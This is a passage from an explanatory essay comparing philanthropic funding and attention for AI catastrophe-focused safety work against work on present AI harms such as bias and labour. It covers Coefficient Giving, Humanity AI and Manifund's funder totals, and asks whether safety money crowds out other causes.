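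Neither study shows whether stories about discrimination or pollution became rarer as a result. Someone could count them in the weeks before and after a burst of doomsday coverage, such as the one in September 2026. The count would need to allow for editors giving AI more space overall, since one kind of story can then grow without another shrinking. It would also need to allow for stories that fit both categories. The hack of Hugging Face was a present harm to the company, but people like Daniel Kokotajlo also saw it as a preview of something much worse.

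### Where the donations go

Funding is easier to measure than attention, and the imbalance in funding is large. The biggest funder of work on AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, describes a roughly sixfold increase in two years. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other main funders and gives best guesses for those that publish no totals.

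On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million effort, on 14 October 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort*, 2025). Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). In Europe, 18 funders have jointly pledged €10 million (European AI & Society Fund, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*).

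| Funding | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2024 | $168 million |
| | 2025 | $351 million |
| | 2026, expected | over $1 billion |
| All funders on Manifund's list | 2025 | about $570 million |
| | 2026, expected | about $1.85 billion |
| Humanity AI | five years | $500 million |
| European AI & Society Fund | joint pledge | €10 million |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. In its first round, Humanity AI gave $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and DAIR, two of the best-known critics of AI hype. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is 320 times the size of either grant.

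The ratio of 18 to one is not a reliable measure of the overall balance. The Manifund total counts some money twice, when one funder passes it to another. It also includes work that is not only about catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the total, lists AI's effects on young people among its concerns. There is no overall total for present harms, because nobody seems to add up what foundations give through their ordinary programmes on labour or civil rights, or what universities, unions and public agencies spend. The gap between the two kinds of philanthropy is probably still wide, but its size is uncertain.

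A wide gap does not prove crowding out, and the donors' history suggests that most of the new safety money did not come at the expense of work on present harms. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. If Tuna and Moskovitz gave less to AI safety, the money would more plausibly go to malaria or farm animals, which Coefficient Giving also funds, than to AI Now. Those causes aren't obviously losing out either, since Coefficient Giving says it is giving them more this year.

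Pledged funding for work on present harms has also grown in absolute terms. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for this work, and two years later Humanity AI promised $500 million. Pledges can include money that foundations would have given anyway, and Humanity AI's first pooled grants came to only $18 million, $10 million of which it set aside for a later open call. But a foundation that had lost interest in present harms would be unlikely to make such a pledge.

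Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, is one of the clearest cases of an institution changing its priorities because AI is improving quickly. In a post, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives rapid progress in capabilities as a reason for moving faster, along with the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. The post adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI were a long way off. Coefficient Giving also funds some of the measurements of that progress. It renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index and the compute data, with $68 million over three years. Some of the evidence about the curve therefore depends on a donor that already takes the curve seriously. That doesn't make Epoch AI's figures wrong, and its staff have published several that point to a slowdown.

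Safety funding may crowd out work on present harms through hiring, if it does so at all. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for top talent, and says its own work is limited mainly by a shortage of staff, not money. Grantees compete for those recruits mostly with AI companies. But a young researcher who could study either biased hiring software or deceptive AI agents will find far more jobs in the second field, and may choose it for that reason even if they think bias matters.
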